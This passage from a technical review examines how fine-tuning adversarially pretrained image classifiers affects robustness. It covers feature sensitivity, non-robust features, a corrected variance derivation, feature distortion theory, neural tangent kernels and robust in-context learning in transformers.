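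In a more controlled test, Nern and colleagues kept the classes and image size the same and trained heads for the CIFAR-100 backbone on increasingly blurred CIFAR-100 images. The strongest blur raised the score from 0.84 to 1.20 and lowered robust accuracy from 46.8% to 35.5%, while clean accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points.

### What happens to the movement after fine-tuning

The earlier sensitivity score no longer applies once training changes the backbone, so Nern and colleagues measured it again after training. They did this for full fine-tuning on clean images and for a two-stage method that trains the head first and then the whole network. Each cell gives robust accuracy, then the sensitivity score.

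| Backbone → new task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Head first, then everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 42.2% / 0.98 | 3.9% / 8.93 | 1.4% / 6.44 |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 56.2% / 2.11 | 40% / 6.68 | 36% / 4.27 |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 56.8% / 1.05 | 7.5% / 6.86 | 27.1% / 3.02 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 15.8% / 15.7 | 38.4% / 12.6 | 44.5% / 9.8 |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 0% / 53.2 | 63.5% / 9.0 | 73.9% / 5.1 |
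| ImageNet → Intel Image | 85.3% / 2.7 | 85.8% / 3.8 | 85.9% / 3.9 |

With the CIFAR-100 backbone, full fine-tuning made the features move three to nine times as far under attack, and robust accuracy fell on every task, as expected from the margin argument. The head also matters. On CIFAR-10, the two-stage network was slightly less robust than the fully fine-tuned one, even though its features moved less. Its longest weight vector was more than three times as long, so the same movement could change its scores more.

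With the ImageNet backbone, full fine-tuning was at least as robust as linear probing on all three tasks. The margin argument allows this because the frozen features were already very sensitive on enlarged images, and clean training on those images happened to make them less sensitive. The attack budget was also small, at 1/255, and Zhang and colleagues likewise found some protection against very mild attacks after full fine-tuning. Without a standard backbone for comparison, it's unclear how much of this robustness came from adversarial pretraining.

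Nern and colleagues found no relationship between the score before transfer and robustness after full fine-tuning. They suggest that a high score may indicate when fine-tuning will do better than linear probing, but this is still a hypothesis because there were only three tasks per backbone.

### Why clean training favours fragile features

The margin argument doesn't explain why clean training would make features more sensitive. The usual explanation is that images contain non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

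*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) makes this precise with a simple data model, which the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) write out with specific numbers. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ 90% of the time. Another $d$ weak features follow

$$x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{10y}{\sqrt d},\,1\right)$$

When $d=10{,}000$, each weak feature has a mean of $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of 1, so it is nearly useless alone. The average of all $d$ weak features has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is practically always right. A classifier that uses this average gets nearly 100% clean accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 90%.

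An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 moves the average from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, so the first classifier's accuracy drops to almost zero. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.2 can't reverse its sign, and the second classifier's accuracy stays at 90%.

Clean training does not favor the second classifier. The best-known evidence that real networks behave this way comes from a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), they showed that models rely substantially on non-robust features, and that these features stop matching the correct label after an attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* also reports that a standard model gives weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label. In a finite training set, some of those correlations arise by chance, and a small new dataset would presumably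 contain more of these chance correlations.

Adversarial pretraining removes or weakens many non-robust features, so a new head has fewer of them to use. Training the whole backbone on clean images can rebuild them. This would explain why robust accuracy fell and clean accuracy rose as Shafahi and colleagues relaxed their penalty on feature drift. In the models analysed by *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), non-robust features cause the entire trade-off between robustness and accuracy. On a task with few useful non-robust features, clean training should then gain little accuracy from them.

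The training method also affects robustness, along with the data. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) describes earlier work in which gradient-based training of a two-layer network can produce an accurate but fragile classifier even when a robust one exists. The feature account predicts which way clean training pushes a network, but not how fast or how far it moves.

### An error in a model of fine-tuning

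Li and colleagues adapted the data model to fine-tuning to motivate the experiments behind their training curves. Their version has one robust feature and $d$ weak features with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. The pretrained classifier gives every weak feature a weight of $1/d$, and fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ to $k$ of them. They ask how large $\eta$ must be for 99% clean accuracy and obtain

$$\eta\ge\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}$$

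This minimum falls as $k$ grows. Li and colleagues conclude that updating more parameters lets a network reach high accuracy using weaker features, which makes it more vulnerable.

The derivation miscalculates the variance of the score. The score is the sum of two parts: the original weights applied to all $d$ weak features, and the added weights applied to $k$ of those features. Its mean is $(d+k)\eta y/d$. Li and colleagues add the variances of the two parts and get $(d+k)/d^2$. This is valid only if the parts are independent, but the two parts share $k$ features.

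In the combined classifier, $k$ features have a weight of $2/d$ and the other $d-k$ have a weight of $1/d$. The variance and the corrected minimum are therefore

$$\frac{4k+(d-k)}{d^2}=\frac{d+3k}{d^2},\qquad \eta\ge\frac{2.33\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}$$

Here is the difference for 100 weak features:

| Weights updated ($k$) | Published minimum for $\eta$ | Corrected minimum for $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
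| 33 | 0.202 | 0.247 |
| 100 | 0.165 | 0.233 |

When fine-tuning updates all 100 weights, it doubles the original classifier's score. Doubling a score can't change its sign, so every decision stays the same and the minimum should too. Updating only some of the weights requires features up to 6% stronger, the opposite of the published trend.

Even with the variance corrected, this model can't show robustness being lost, because it has none to lose when the robust feature has zero weight before and after fine-tuning. The strength $\eta$ is a property of the data, so fine-tuning can't lower it. An attacker who can change each feature by $\varepsilon$ flips the prediction on a typical example once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\eta$, whichever weights fine-tuning has increased. The measured training curves don't depend on this model.

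A more relevant model would start with all the weight on the strong feature. In the example with 10,000 weak features, let $\bar x$ be their average and let the score be $x_0+10c\,\bar x$, so the second term is about $cy$. A robust classifier starts at $c=0$. Clean training increases $c$ because the second term nearly always favours the correct label, which reduces the cross-entropy loss.

Once $c$ exceeds about 1, the weak features outweigh the strong one and clean accuracy rises from 90% to nearly 100%. But under the attack of 0.2, the strong feature shrinks to 0.8 and the second term becomes $-cy$, so robust accuracy collapses at around $c=0.8$, before clean accuracy has improved. Real networks change more gradually, but the example shows that clean training can destroy robustness that was there at the start.

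### Feature distortion

Another theory concerns what happens to inputs unlike the training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied a two-layer linear network $f(x)=v^\top Bx$, where $B$ computes the features and $v$ is the head. With training inputs in the rows of $X$, targets $Y$ and squared loss, the gradient for the feature layer is

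$$\nabla_B\hat L=2v\,(XB^\top v-Y)^\top X$$

Fine-tuning changes the features only in directions that the training data cover. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $Xu=0$ and training never changes $Bu$. The head adjusts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

Suppose the inputs are two-dimensional, the correct output and the pretrained feature are both $x_1+x_2$, and every training input has $x_2=0$. Linear probing learns a head weight of 1 and predicts the correct output for every input, including those with $x_2\neq 0$.

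When the head starts at 0, full fine-tuning changes both the head and the feature's weight on $x_1$. With very small steps, it ends with a head of 0.786 and a feature of $1.272x_1+x_2$. Their product, $x_1+0.786x_2$, is correct on the training data, but its coefficient on $x_2$ is 21% too low. If the head starts at 1, the training error is already zero, so the weights don't change.

The general theorem gives a minimum error for fine-tuning on shifted test data:

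$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}}\ge\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\,\varphi^2/\|w_\star\|_2)}{(1+\|w_\star\|_2)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

- $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is positive when the shifted inputs vary in every direction.
- The cosine measures how far the pretrained features $R_0$ overlap with the directions $S^\perp$ missing from the training data, and $k$ is the number of features.
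- $\varphi$ measures how badly the initial head is aligned with the best one, and $w_\star$ is the correct linear function.
- $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. If it is large, the right side is negative and the theorem gives no useful limit.

The minimum applies at every moment of training, so early stopping can't avoid it. The remedy is to train the head first, which reduces $\varphi$. Kumar and colleagues prove that this gives zero error on shifted data when the pretrained features are perfect, but linear probing alone also does so in that case. They couldn't prove a similar result for imperfect features.

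Their experiments with deep networks support training the head first and then the whole network. Average accuracy across ten distribution shifts was 59.3% for full fine-tuning, 66.2% for linear probing and 68.9% for the two-stage method. The two-stage method also had the highest average accuracy on ordinary test data, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less than full fine-tuning.

None of this concerns adversarial perturbations, so applying it to them is an inference. Kumar and colleagues note that their error on shifted data can be written as a worst-case error over all inputs up to a certain size. But those inputs can be completely unlike any training image, whereas an adversarial example has to stay close to a real image.

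In the two-dimensional example, distortion makes the model less sensitive to perturbations. A perturbation of length 0.1 can change the fine-tuned model's output by at most 0.127, compared with 0.141 for the linear probe. A model can therefore be wrong in directions its training data did not cover without being easy to attack in those directions. The theory might still apply to deep networks if clean training leaves their later layers poorly matched to the features of attacked images, but the theorem does not establish this.

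The evidence on the remedy is also mixed. In Nern's experiments with the CIFAR-100 backbone, training the head first raised robust accuracy on Intel Image from 7.5% to 27.1% but lowered it slightly on the other two tasks.

### Training every weight with fixed features

A network can also be trained so that every weight changes while the features stay fixed. Start from weights $\theta_0$ and approximate the network's output for nearby weights by a straight line:

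$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)$$

The gradient on the right acts as a feature vector with one entry for every weight. If it stays fixed, training resembles linear probing with millions of features. The *neural tangent kernel* of two images is the inner product of their gradient vectors, and it determines how much a training step on one image changes the output for the other.

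In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) tested whether such features keep their robustness under clean training. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, fixed its gradient features and batch-normalisation statistics, and trained the straight-line model on clean CIFAR-10 images. They also removed the original output $f_{\theta_0}(x)$ so that the new classifier could not reuse the adversarially trained network's predictions. The new classifier's robust accuracy under PGD was 55.46%, compared with 51.77% for the original network.

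Another experiment stopped adversarial training after ten epochs and compared fixed features with ordinary gradient training, again subtracting the original output. Kernel distance measures how much the tangent kernel changed, with 0 meaning no change.

| Clean training after ten adversarial epochs | Batch statistics | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.33% | 48.73% | – |
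| Fixed features | Frozen | 81.73% | 62.09% | 0 |
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.0001 | Frozen | 82.11% | 44.99% | 0.0140 |
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.01 | Frozen | 82.21% | 44.39% | 0.0290 |
| Straight-line model | Free | 30.80% | 19.45% | 0.0012 |
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.01 | Free | 43.22% | 14.28% | 0.0624 |

Ordinary training, which let the features change, ended 17 points below the fixed-feature model but only 4 points below the starting network. How far the kernel moves doesn't predict the loss of accuracy well. When kernel movement doubled from 0.0140 to 0.0290, robust accuracy fell by less than a point. Freeing the batch statistics in the straight-line model drastically lowered both accuracies but hardly changed the kernel.

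A bigger problem is the control, in which Loo and colleagues also fixed the features of a standard network, which had no robustness of its own, and trained a classifier on them with clean images. That classifier had 41.41% robust accuracy, so adversarial pretraining accounts for only about 14 points of the 55.46%. They conclude that standard networks learn robust features that their final classifiers barely use.

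Weak attacks could also explain the result. Adversarial training on the standard network's fixed features gave 76.15% robust accuracy, far above the 51.77% from ordinary adversarial training. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that PGD was designed to fool ordinary networks and is unproven against these models. A stronger attack might lower all the fixed-feature scores.

Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that over-parameterised networks trained in this nearly linear regime can remain vulnerable to an attack that takes a single gradient step. Fixed features alone therefore don't guarantee robustness. Loo's experiments also tested only the original task, where features from adversarial training already suit the classes.

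### Adapting without changing any weights

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* analyzes a transformer that learns new tasks from clean examples in its input. It also shows that clean examples can be enough for robustness because pretraining has already fixed how cautiously the model uses them.

Each task in the proof has two classes, whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Both classes have the same covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how widely inputs spread in each direction. The tasks share $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ but differ in how the data is rotated.

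Before rotation, the best ordinary classifier has weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The best robust classifier has weights

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{where}\quad \tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|_2=\text{the length of the largest allowed perturbation}$$

The extra term $\tau$ acts like added variance in every direction. Suppose one direction has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The ordinary classifier gives the second direction 20 times as much weight as the first because its variance is so small. But a perturbation of length 0.39 can flip the sign of the second mean. For perturbations of that length, $\tau$ is about 0.5, and the robust classifier gives the second direction only 0.6 times as much weight as the first.

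The transformer infers the new task's rotation from the clean examples. It needs no adversarial examples of that task because it learned during adversarial pretraining how much to downweight fragile directions. Its weights stay fixed, so clean training cannot undo this downweighting.

With enough layers, the transformer's robust error can approach the best possible error at a rate proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of clean examples. It needs one layer for each distinct variance among the directions that help separate the classes. The perturbation must be shorter than $\mu$, or an attacker could cancel the difference between the classes entirely. An earlier analysis covered only one layer and a narrower data model, and it bounded the expected margin, not robust accuracy.

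The explanation depends on every task being a rotated version of one Gaussian problem. Each new task then has exactly the same mix of strong and fragile directions as the pretraining tasks, so the same discount remains correct. The theorem doesn't cover a move from ImageNet to classifying car models, which changes both which details are useful and how easily an attacker can alter them.
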